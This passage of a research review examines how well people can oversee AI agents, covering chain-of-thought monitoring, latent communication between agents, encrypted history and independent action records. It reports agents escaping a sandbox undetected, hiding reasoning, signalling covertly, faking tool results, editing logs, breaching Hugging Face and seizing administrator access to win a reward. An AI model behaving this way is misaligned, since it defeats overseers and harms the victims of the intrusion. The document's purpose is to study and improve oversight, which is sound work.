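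Depth alone doesn't obviously explain the result either. Astra is perhaps two or three times as deep as its predecessors, while the rated difficulty of the problems rose almost sevenfold. Nobody has shown that difficulty should rise in proportion to depth, but the gap means there could be another cause.

OpenAI looked for causes in its November 2026 study of how each stage of development affects monitoring. It found that both lower perplexity and some changes of architecture improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* tokens, then

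perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ).

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link: models built on base models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. This is a correlation, and successive models differ in other ways too. But it makes sense. Human authors skip steps, and to predict the line after a skipped step, a model has to work the step out within a single pass.

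Lowering perplexity is also the whole purpose of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. A developer could therefore reject loops and latent reasoning and still find that each new model needs to write less. The requirement that everything stay legible usually exempts computation within a single pass, on the assumption that a model can't do much harm there. That assumption weakens as prediction improves, even if the rule and the architecture stay the same.

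UK AISI also tested monitors that read only an agent's actions, as agents tried to escape a simulated sandbox. With the weakest protections, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Its usual safeguards were off. As with written reasoning, long and complicated misbehaviour was easier to catch, and the monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

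The institute learned some of what it knows about these models from their written reasoning. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2's reasoning addressed whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Ward and colleagues think a model could already make some judgements without writing them down, including whether a situation is a test. If a model still made that judgement but stopped writing it down, evaluators might mistake good behaviour under observation for good behaviour in general.

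### When the written reasoning isn't the real reasoning

Even a long, clear chain of thought may misdescribe how a model reached its answer. A model might settle on an answer in one pass and then write a plausible argument for it. Researchers can test for this by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it rarely does, the model probably didn't rely on that reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete and claim only that they contain enough to be worth monitoring.

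Training can widen the gap between the reasoning a model writes and the reasoning it uses. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks safe or polite, it may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does. Many developers try not to reward or penalise the chain of thought for this reason, but training can still affect it indirectly. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answers to please people can change the reasoning too. If developers repeatedly use the chain of thought to find and fix cheating across training runs, they may select for models whose cheating doesn't show there. Heavy training on results alone may also let the reasoning drift away from ordinary English, because it doesn't reward the model for being understandable.

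A model could also disguise its reasoning deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models can do this. Its test, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain relevant words or to write only in lower case. A model's controllability is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

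The 13 models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They understood the instruction, and often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, but kept doing so. Larger models did somewhat better. Control got worse with longer reasoning, and in one small open model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards correct results. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

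OpenAI called this good news but said it didn't know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. Within six months, controllability had risen sharply. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the March finding. In its November study, OpenAI says that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

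Following an instruction to write in lower case is very different from hiding a plan that nobody asked for. UK AISI's tests also relied on explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content, but they struggled to keep doing so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. OpenAI also treats controllability and reasoning without a chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability. Both have moved in a direction that suggests monitoring is getting harder, and OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

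Korbak and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warned that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the task didn't require one, and that fewer tasks will require one as models improve. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important work. More advanced models may learn to hide what they are doing even when they have to write their reasoning down. In *An Alien Mind*, published five days after the Astra report, Pachocki (2026) conceded that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on this kind of monitoring.

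The position paper's last caveat points the other way. A firm promise never to touch the chain of thought could rule out training that makes models safer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes one such method, a final stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. In terms of uncertainty H, the goal is roughly to make

H(output, given the prompt) − H(output, given the prompt and the chain of thought)

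as large as possible. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The researchers tried it on three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor. Monitoring improved in all three.

The decline may therefore be partly reversible, at least while models still write out their reasoning. But a chain of thought can reveal a lot about the output without including the real reason for it. If the repair agent writes "I will book Harris Plumbing" and then does so, a monitor can predict the booking but not explain why the agent prefers that firm.

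## What passes between agents that exchange internal states instead of text?

Agents that share a task have to pass on what they have worked out. Today they do this in text, which an overseer can read. But writing is slow, and a sentence leaves out most of what the sender computed. Some researchers have therefore built systems in which agents send each other hidden states or KV caches directly, which they call latent communication. It is similar to latent reasoning, in which a single model carries hidden states from one step to the next.

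### The origin of "neuralese"

The term "neuralese" comes from *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017), which studied small neural networks that learned to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of numbers. Nobody had decided what the numbers should mean, so the paper counted a list of numbers and an English phrase as translations of each other if both would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the situation. In a driving game, for example, a message would mean "heading north" if it gave the other player the same expectations as those words would.

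The same year, researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), about agents that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. The agents learned English from human negotiations and then practised bargaining, with a reward for getting good deals. The reward didn't depend on writing good English, so when both agents kept learning, their messages drifted into repetitive strings of English words. The researchers wanted agents that could bargain with people, so they let only one agent learn and made its partner a fixed imitation of a human negotiator. News reports soon exaggerated this, claiming that the agents had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down in alarm. The agents had exchanged words, not internal states, and nobody showed that the garbled messages hid a plan.

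### Handing over a KV cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, a system in which every agent is a copy of the same model and only the last one writes text. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn.

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its KV cache.
2. The planner then takes up to 80 Coconut-style steps, feeding its final hidden state back in as the next input, and each step adds to the cache. (A fixed matrix first converts the hidden state into the form the model expects as input.)
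3. The software copies the planner's whole cache, layer by layer, and places it in front of the critic's own.
4. The critic reads its instructions and takes its own unwritten steps. At each step it can draw on the planner's keys and values as well as its own, so it continues almost as if it had done the planner's work itself.
5. The refiner does the same with the growing cache, and the solver finally writes an answer.

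This needs no extra training, because agents with the same weights produce keys and values in the same format. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Task | One model | Four agents using text | LatentMAS | Speed compared with text agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 3.2 times |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 2.1 times |
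| Short programs (MBPP+) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 2.8 times |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 4.1 times |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 6.8 times |

Across nine tasks, Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 14.6% over a single model and 2.8% over agents that pass text in the same order. In percentage points, these gains average about 8 and 1.5. When several specialists report to a summariser instead, the gains are 13.3% and 4.6%. So most of the improvement in accuracy comes from using several agents, and little from replacing text with caches. (AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the difference in the table amounts to one more correct answer.) The gains in speed and output length are clearer, with LatentMAS running about four times as fast as the text agents and producing 71 to 84% fewer output tokens.

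### Sending hidden states, or translating a cache

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden states instead of caches. In its system, Interlat, one agent writes a plan while the software collects the final-layer hidden state behind each token. The second agent receives those hidden states instead of the words. Models don't normally take another model's hidden states as input, so Du and colleagues trained the receiver and a small adapter to interpret them.

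In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Interlat with Qwen2.5-7B as the receiver completed 70.5% of familiar tasks, compared with 64.3% when the same plan arrived as text and 62.1% with no message. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Interlat scored 36.9%, above the 34.4% for text messages but below the 38.4% for a single model trained to write out its reasoning.

Du and colleagues also shortened the message to eight hidden states, which cut the time to produce it from 9.2 seconds to 0.39. A sender trained to compress its messages took only 0.20 seconds. With that sender's short messages, the receiver completed 66.4% of familiar tasks but only 60.5% of unfamiliar ones, slightly fewer than the 62.2% it completed with no message.

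Different models have caches of different sizes, and the same numbers mean different things in each. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min et al., 2025) therefore trains a small network to convert the sender's cache into the receiver's format. Both models read the same question, and the network merges the converted cache with the receiver's own. A learned gate at each layer turns the merging on or off.

In Fu and colleagues' main tests, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. On general-knowledge questions it scored 35.5% alone, 41.0% with a written message from an equally small model, and 42.9% with that model's cache. Across four tests, scores averaged 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with caches than with text, depending on the sender. They report that sharing caches was also 2.5 times as fast on average, since the sender doesn't have to write anything.

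### How much a message could hold

People who favour latent communication often point to how much more an internal state can hold than a sentence. Suppose an agent sends a message of 200 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000. Each token is one choice among 150,000, so the message carries at most

200 × log₂ 150,000 ≈ 3,400 bits.

Now take a model with the dimensions of Qwen3-8B. It has 36 layers, and at each layer it computes 8 separate sets of keys and values (called heads) for every token. Each key and each value is a list of 128 numbers of 16 bits. The KV cache for the same 200 tokens therefore holds

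200 × 36 × 8 × 2 × 128 × 16 ≈ 236 million bits.

That is about 30 megabytes, or nearly 70,000 times the limit for the text.

Zou and colleagues make a similar argument about single hidden states. They assume that each of a hidden state's *d* dimensions can independently express a concept, its opposite or neither. Matching the number of possible states would then take

d · log 3 / log V

tokens from a vocabulary of size V, which is about 377 tokens for Qwen3-8B. This counts the states that would be possible under the assumption, whether or not a model ever uses them.

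The size of a cache says little about how much information is in it. Since the text and the model's weights determine the cache, it can't contain more information than the text, or in terms of uncertainty H, with the weights known:

H(cache) ≤ H(everything the sender read).

LatentMAS's unwritten steps don't change this, because they involve no random choices. If the sender and receiver run the same model and have read the same question, the sender's cache contains nothing the receiver couldn't have computed itself. The cache may still save the receiver work, just as being given the product of two long numbers saves multiplying them.

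The cache can give the receiver new information when the sender has read something the receiver hasn't. For example, if only the sender has seen a tenant's photo of a leaking boiler, the cache can convey what the photo shows. But the receiver still has to use that information, and Zou and colleagues' comparison of accuracies doesn't test whether it does.

### Swapping one message for another

A student might do better in an exam after getting a note from a friend. If the student does just as well with a note about some other question, the contents of the note can't be the reason. Several research groups applied this test to latent communication in 2026. They replaced the message a receiver should have got with one that the same sender had produced for a different problem, and left everything else alone. This divides the gain into two parts:

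right message − no message = (wrong message − no message) + (right message − wrong message).

Only the last difference depends on what the message contains.

*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) did this with LatentMAS. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

| Model and task | Total effect of the message | Effect of a wrong message | Added by the right message |
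|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

In the first row, the benefit of a useful message roughly cancels the harm of having any message at all, so communication appears to have almost no effect. In the last row, a message about an unrelated problem produced most of the 10-point gain, so most of that gain is not evidence of successful teamwork. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, so some of these differences, including the 1.9-point difference in the last row, could be due to chance.

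Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, with 500 questions per condition and repeated runs. On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer alone, it hardly mattered which message it received. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K with both the right and the wrong caches. In each of the seven combinations of Qwen3 model and task, they ruled out an effect as large as the 2.8-point gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported for LatentMAS, though they found a benefit of 1.5 points in one. Mistral-Nemo-12B, from another model family, scored about a point lower with the right caches, a difference that could be due to chance.

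The caches did affect the receivers. When Cheng and colleagues sent random numbers of the same average size and spread instead, accuracy on these tests collapsed, usually to almost zero. On medical questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell 14.7 points with a cache of zeros but only 0.4 points with a cache from the wrong question. Apparently, the receivers benefited from having a well-formed cache, even one from the wrong question. The accuracies Zou and colleagues reported may well be correct, but the audit undermines their explanation that agents do better because they receive each other's thoughts intact.

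Fu and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion for Cache-to-Cache. When they replaced the sender with a second copy of the receiver, the general knowledge score fell only from 42.9% to 42.2%. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, later swapped messages in both LatentMAS and Cache-to-Cache. The systems gained up to 15.4 points over the receiver alone, but the right message accounted for at most 0.6 of those points. Stronger senders didn't help much either, since the combined Cache-to-Cache system's score rose by only 3.5 points as the senders' own scores rose by 30.

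### When only the sender has the facts

Cheng and colleagues also built a test that the receiver could not pass alone. The sender read four invented facts, each linking a made-up name to a made-up word. The receiver saw only a question about which of the four names went with a certain word, so guessing would score 25%.

| Method | What the sender passes on | Message with the needed fact | Message with irrelevant facts |
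|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | The whole cache | 100% | 24.3% |
| KVComm | The cache from 11 of 36 layers | 31.6% | 23.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache | A translated cache | 23.0% | 21.3% |

Qwen3-8B was the receiver in each case. LatentMAS transmitted the private facts perfectly. When Cheng and colleagues delivered a cache from a different example, about 64% of the receiver's answers matched the facts in that cache, so the receiver was using the cache's contents even when they misled it. KVComm, which sends only selected layers, transmitted a little of the information. They detected no transfer with Cache-to-Cache, but they tested only one released version of its translator.

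Better methods are already appearing. In Wu and colleagues' system, also called Draft-KV, the sender drafts an answer and passes on the keys and values it computed while drafting. With Qwen3-8B as the sender, a tiny receiver scored 78.0% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 37.5% without a message and 36.4% with messages meant for other questions. Nearly all of the gain therefore depends on receiving the message meant for the question. Overseers can't take reassurance for long from the weak results of earlier systems.

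*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* examined the messages in a four-agent system. From a hidden state, simple classifiers could tell almost perfectly which task the agents were working on and which agent had produced it. But the agents' states mostly duplicated each other and left most of the available space unused. They contained signs of whether an answer was correct, but so did the states of a single model working alone. The study concludes that the states' apparent richness comes from the underlying model, not from coordination the agents have learned. This fits a result that Zhang and Emu cite from *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026), where a compressed cache could work as well as a full one or better.

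### What the audits mean for an overseer

Developers who say that their agents benefit from exchanging internal states should now have to show that the wrong states don't help as much. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) applies this swap test to models that revise whole blocks of text, and also tests whether a message still works if it arrives late. Du and colleagues had included a swap in their original experiments, where replacing the message with one from another task lowered Interlat's success on familiar tasks only from 70.5% to 61.4%, even though training had rewarded the receiver for responding differently to right and wrong messages.

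An overseer can use the same test without reading the messages. If swapping them doesn't change the results, the agents could probably do the job without their private channel and would lose little by giving it up. If the results do change, the agents are passing something important through a channel that nobody can read. On the evidence so far, this is most likely when the agents hold different information, as two companies' agents do when they negotiate.

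Swapping a message can reveal that it mattered, but not what it contained. Suppose the agent that arranges repairs exchanges caches with a plumbing firm's agent, and the agreed price changes when an engineer substitutes a cache from another job. The original cache might have contained an honest estimate of the work or an offer of a kickback. Finding no effect is also weak evidence that a message didn't matter, because the audits measured only whether answers were right. Two agents could solve every mathematics problem equally well with or without the right messages and still use those messages to agree on something else.

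Some latent systems also produce text. In Draft-KV and the full-length version of Interlat, the sender writes text first, and an overseer could keep it. But the receiver gets the internal states, which may contain more information than the text. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes out some text from the same starting point. In a check of 100 mathematics problems, this text was nearly always right when the final answer was right and usually wrong when the answer was wrong. But the next agent never receives that text, and the two could match simply because hard problems cause errors in the text and the hidden reasoning independently.

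Tools that examine the cache are at an early stage. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes one that caught 93.1% of messages in which a fact had changed and raised false alarms on about 5% of normal messages. If 10 messages in 10,000 contained such a change, this tool would catch about nine and raise about 500 false alarms. The test messages were artificial, with known facts to look for. Du and colleagues acknowledge that latent messages complicate monitoring and could in theory help agents get around safety measures that work on language.

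### Ordinary words with private meanings

A company could avoid all this by requiring its agents to write to each other in English, but a reader still might not understand them. Training agents together rewards them for understanding each other, whether or not anyone else can, so their words can take on private meanings. For example, they might start using "standard visit" for a job at an inflated price. They could do this without intending to deceive anyone. People who work together also develop shorthand, as did the agents in the Hugging Face incident.

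A message with an ordinary meaning can also carry a second one in its wording, because there are usually several natural ways to write a sentence. If a sender can choose freely between two wordings at 20 places in an email, those choices can encode 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged meanings. A reader who doesn't know the arrangement sees only the ordinary meaning. Twenty bits is tiny compared with a KV cache, but a sender needs only one bit to accept or refuse a bribe.

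Overseers can have a separate model reword each message before delivery, keeping its meaning but removing any pattern in the wording. If the receiver then behaves differently, the original wording probably mattered in a way it shouldn't have. But rewording can't remove signals in the content. An agent could signal something by offering Tuesday at ten instead of Tuesday at two, and any faithful rewording would preserve that choice. Developers can also train agents with many different partners, including people, so that private meanings stop being useful. The Facebook researchers did something similar when they gave their learning agent a fixed partner that imitated people.

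Requiring text therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, but it helps. It limits a 200-token message to a few thousand bits and gives an overseer something to read, question and compare with what the agents later do. Agents that want to hide information in text also have to write a message that makes sense. Agents that exchange caches don't face this constraint, because a cache has no ordinary meaning to preserve.

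### Whether any product uses it

No deployed product is known to use latent communication. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026) state in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* that agents in every deployed multi-agent system of this kind communicate through natural-language text. Companies rarely publish how their internal systems work, so an undisclosed exception is possible.

Text has practical advantages. Any model can read it, whereas caches normally work only between copies of the same model or with a specially trained translator. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, a receiver could answer questions about a missing fact using the cache of another copy that had read it, but every attempt to share internal states between model families failed. Customers who use a model over the internet usually can't access its hidden states or cache. The benefit of sharing internal states may also be small.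 Deng and colleagues cite a controlled study in which a latent channel matched text but never beat it.

AI companies already reuse KV caches to avoid processing the same text twice, for example when many requests begin with the same instructions. The text still exists and anyone with access to it can read it, so this isn't latent communication. But much of the machinery needed for latent communication is already in place. A company that runs thousands of copies of its own model on its own servers doesn't need to translate internal states between them, and it would save the most by letting them exchange those states instead of text.

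## Can people follow what an agent does through its tools?

Agents can reason in hidden states and swap KV caches, but they affect the outside world only by calling tools. Most tool calls are short pieces of text, so an overseer can read most of what an agent does when it emails tenants and books plumbers. But agents also run compiled programs, search databases with lists of numbers, click on screens and move robots. An overseer could have every entry in the tool trace of such an agent and still not know what it did.

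### Actions that people can't read

Suppose the repair agent writes a payment program that must ask the manager before spending more than £300. A programmer can find that limit in the source code. Compiling the program turns it into machine code. On one common type of processor, the instruction to compare a number with 300 is the five bytes 3D 2C 01 00 00, and changing the second and third bytes to B8 0B would raise the limit to £3,000. Someone with only the compiled file would have to find those bytes among perhaps millions. Decompilers can turn machine code back into something like source code, but usually without the names and comments that explained it. Keeping the source code and compiling it again on a separate computer is easier. If the result matches the file the agent ran, the overseer can read the source code instead.

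A person can understand a database command without knowing what effect it will have. "Cancel every booking that nobody has confirmed" might cancel three bookings or three thousand, depending on what the database holds when the command runs. An agent's long scripts have this problem at many steps, and they also take time to read.

Many agents also search documents by meaning. Software turns the query into a list *q* of perhaps 1,536 numbers, does the same for each stored document *d*, and returns the documents with the highest

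similarity = q · d / (|q| |d|).

If the trace contains only those numbers and the document names, nobody can tell what the agent was looking for. Saving the query's original words fixes that, but it doesn't show why a glowing review of Harris Plumbing scored 0.82 and made the list while a complaint scored 0.81 and did not.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen may leave a record such as "click at 412, 688". If a banner loads and pushes everything down by 60 pixels, the same click might land on "Pay now" instead of "Save draft", so the overseer needs the screenshot from just before the click. A robot arm with seven joints that receives new commands 100 times a second produces 42,000 numbers a minute. A video would show whether the arm dropped a cup, but those numbers don't.

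In most of these cases, the overseer can follow the action if someone saves one more thing, such as the source code, the query text or the screenshot. They have to save it when the action happens, since the page or database may have changed by the next day.

### History that comes back encrypted

Companies that build agents on someone else's model usually resend the earlier conversation with each request. This gets expensive on long tasks, so model developers offer compaction, which replaces the history with something shorter. OpenAI's current guide to compaction describes the replacement as an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

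xAI offers much the same. In the example in xAI's *Context Compaction*, a single unreadable item replaces 45 messages, and a conversation of 12,000 tokens shrinks to a record of 800. Compaction drops lengthy tool output, and the guide tells developers that they can safely delete the original messages. That is safe for continuing the conversation, but a developer who follows the advice without keeping a copy elsewhere destroys the readable history.

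Saving the original messages doesn't show what the agent can still see after compaction. Suppose the property manager told the agent this morning to stop using Harris Plumbing, and after a compaction the agent books Harris again. The manager can find the instruction in the saved messages but can't tell whether compaction removed it or the agent ignored it.

Developers also withhold written reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Newer models return no reasoning text by default, though customers can ask for a summary written by a different model. Customers receive the full reasoning in encrypted form and send it back unchanged so that the model can continue. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that rivals could train their own models on the raw reasoning, and that it can contain private information.

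These are serious reasons, but the encryption also hides the reasoning from a customer who is trying to oversee an agent. Anthropic's servers can decrypt it, so Anthropic is in a better position to monitor the agent than the customer is. Tool calls still come back in readable form, so for many customers the tool trace is the most detailed record they have.

### One payment from request to effect

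The repair agent's £60 deposit shows how much can happen between a request and its effect.

| Step | What a person could read | What is lost if only the agent's own account survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model writes a request to pay Harris Plumbing £60 | The whole request | The exact account and amount it asked for |
| 2. The property company's software checks the request, adds the bank password and sends it | The software's log | Whether the software changed or blocked anything |
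| 3. The request crosses the internet in encrypted form | Its destination, time and size | Any sign that other data left at the same time |
| 4. The bank moves the money | The bank statement | Whether the payment happened, and how many times |
| 5. The bank's reply reaches the model as text | The reply, if the software saves all of it | Errors and warnings that the agent passed over |
| 6. The agent emails the manager to say that it has paid | The email | Nothing |

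The agent's account can be wrong even if the agent is honest. Suppose the bank makes a £60 payment but its confirmation gets lost. The agent assumes the payment failed and tries again, and this time the confirmation arrives. The agent reports one payment of £60, but the bank statement shows two, totalling £120.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident substituted their faked commands between steps 1 and 5, after the model wrote its request and before it received the reply.

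### Records that agents write and records that they can't

An agent's final email, its chain of thought and any log it can edit are agent-written records. An independent record comes from software outside the agent's control, such as the tool, the network or the operating system. The operating system can record which programs ran and which files they opened. The network can record that data was sent out, and the recipient, such as a bank, can record what arrived. A record is independent only if the agent can't change it, so a log kept by the operating system stops being independent once the agent has administrator access to the machine.

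Henry describes the main evidence from the Hugging Face incident, about 1,300 transcripts, as "the system describing itself". This is true of the reasoning in the transcripts but only partly of the tool calls. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often edited the log files they could reach inside their own containers, the closed environments where their code ran. OpenAI recorded the transcripts through a separate mechanism, so these edits didn't affect them. Some agents suspected this, including one that reasoned that the logs used for scoring were probably stored where it couldn't modify them.

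The agents had more success faking results as they happened. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in 7% of transcripts, or at least 96, and every fake they found was easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the AI classifier that searched for fakes missed several, including one by the agent that had set up the main message board. The investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes, but they would have expected to find some moderately sophisticated ones if agents had managed very sophisticated ones.

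OpenAI states in its report on the breach that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But the transcripts it gave the investigators contain altered output, which is hard to reconcile with that statement. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only attempts to rewrite entries after they were logged. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempts to rewrite entries either.

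### How people pieced the incident together

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own records. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security data connected several warning signs. The company could see what the attacker had done but didn't know whose model was behind it.

While stopping the attack, Hugging Face also recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had taken over. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions from those logs and matches them against the platform's own logs. An attacker's logs would be weak evidence alone, but they are much stronger when the victim's systems recorded the same events. However, much of what the agents had sent was encrypted, and Hugging Face needed an AI model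 to decipher most of it. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

OpenAI linked the agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Its staff found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could have identified the source of the attack as confidently from its own records alone.

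An independent record had also given OpenAI an early warning. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the cybersecurity test and found that agents were using a store of software packages as a message board. The staff on call misjudged these findings and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have given more than a day's warning. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, yet they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. In this incident, what the agents wrote was in some ways more revealing than the record of their actions. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would check their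 actions, although OpenAI hadn't set up that check. They might have been more careful with their reasoning if they had expected someone to read it.

### What a good record contains

An overseer needs to know the order of events. If the manager approved a £400 repair at 10:05, it matters whether the agent paid at 10:04 or 10:06. The transcripts from the incident had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action happened, and OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so they could test their estimation method. At least three agents seem to have faked a tool result before the agent whose method was the first to spread did, but the investigators couldn't rule out an error in their timestamps.

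A record also needs evidence of who did something and on whose authority. OpenAI had given many of its research agents the same password for the package store, so a log that identifies users by password can't distinguish between them. The agents had the same problem on their message board, where anyone could post under any name. After one accidentally impersonated another, some began adding digital signatures, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

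Comparing the state of a system before and after an action can expose a false record. An agent tested one of the faking methods with a command that should have created a file. The command appeared to have run, but the file wasn't there. Snapshots of the folder before and after would show this to an overseer who knew nothing about how the fake worked. The snapshots have to be stored outside the agent's environment, though. Resets of the agents' containers wiped recent activity from many transcripts, and the investigators estimate they had records of a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board.

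Finally, a record needs protection from later changes. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = hash(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If someone changes entry 50, its fingerprint and every later one change too. An overseer who has stored the latest fingerprint somewhere safe will notice. This would stop agents from secretly changing past entries, which they tried and apparently failed to do in July. It would not have stopped the faked results, because those were already false when they entered the record.

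### Three ways to oversee actions

Developers could limit agents to tools whose use is easy to follow. Instead of a general command line, the repair agent would get one tool that books a visit and another that pays a named firm up to a fixed amount. A manager could read every call, and the agent could do little else. The strongest objection is that people approve a tool for its expected uses, and an agent may find others. OpenAI provided the package store so that agents could install software without direct internet access, but the agents used it to message each other and then to reach the internet. OpenAI later removed the store from that environment. Narrower tools leave less room for unexpected uses, but an agent that develops software can't do much without running code.

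Overseers could also require the agent to state plainly what it intends before each action, then check the statement against the effects. The agent might write "pay Harris Plumbing £60 and change nothing else", and separate software would compare the accounts before and after. This works even if the agent acts through a compiled program that nobody can read. But a statement can match the measured effects and still hide the purpose. As part of the break-in, an agent submitted a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories with the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The change did make the CI system, which tests code automatically, send a network signal, and nobody merged it, so a simple comparison might have found nothing wrong.

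AI reviewers may not notice the difference. The AI system that summarised this episode for Wijk and colleagues didn't make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When they had a second system look again, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

An overseer could also judge an agent only by its effects. The agent's actions then don't need to be legible, and an honest agent can use whatever method works best. The main weakness of this approach is that an agent can get the right result in an unacceptable way. OpenAI's report describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post whose "updated" time read noon on 22 April 2025. The website had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access to the machine and changed the time. The post showed the correct time and the agent received its reward, which made similar behaviour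 more likely. Judging by effects can also miss harm that doesn't change the things an overseer would inspect, as when the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private repositories without altering the originals.

The right choice depends largely on whether someone can undo the action. Judging by effects is reasonable when the repair agent drafts a rota, because the manager can fix a bad one. A payment or a change to the agent's own permissions calls for a narrow tool and a check beforehand. For work that requires general tools, comparing stated intentions with independently measured effects is probably the best of the three, as long as the overseer doesn't treat a match as proof of good intentions.

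In OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review calls that need special permission before they run. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. But a reviewer that sees only the model's request could approve a harmless command while the computer runs a different one. To catch that, the overseer needs a record from the machine that runs the command. OpenAI is now adding sensors to its host machines to detect suspicious activity.

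## Does seeing more make overseers better?

When a record has a gap, the usual remedy is to show the overseer more, such as a screenshot, a second log or the agent's reasoning. This assumes that an overseer who sees more will judge better. Experiments with AI monitors and with people support the assumption in some conditions and contradict it in others.

### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

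In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI compared monitors that read only a model's actions with monitors that also read its chain of thought, on coding tasks where the model could cheat its scorer. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that the monitors that also read the chain of thought did better. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI later found the same advantage in practical settings.

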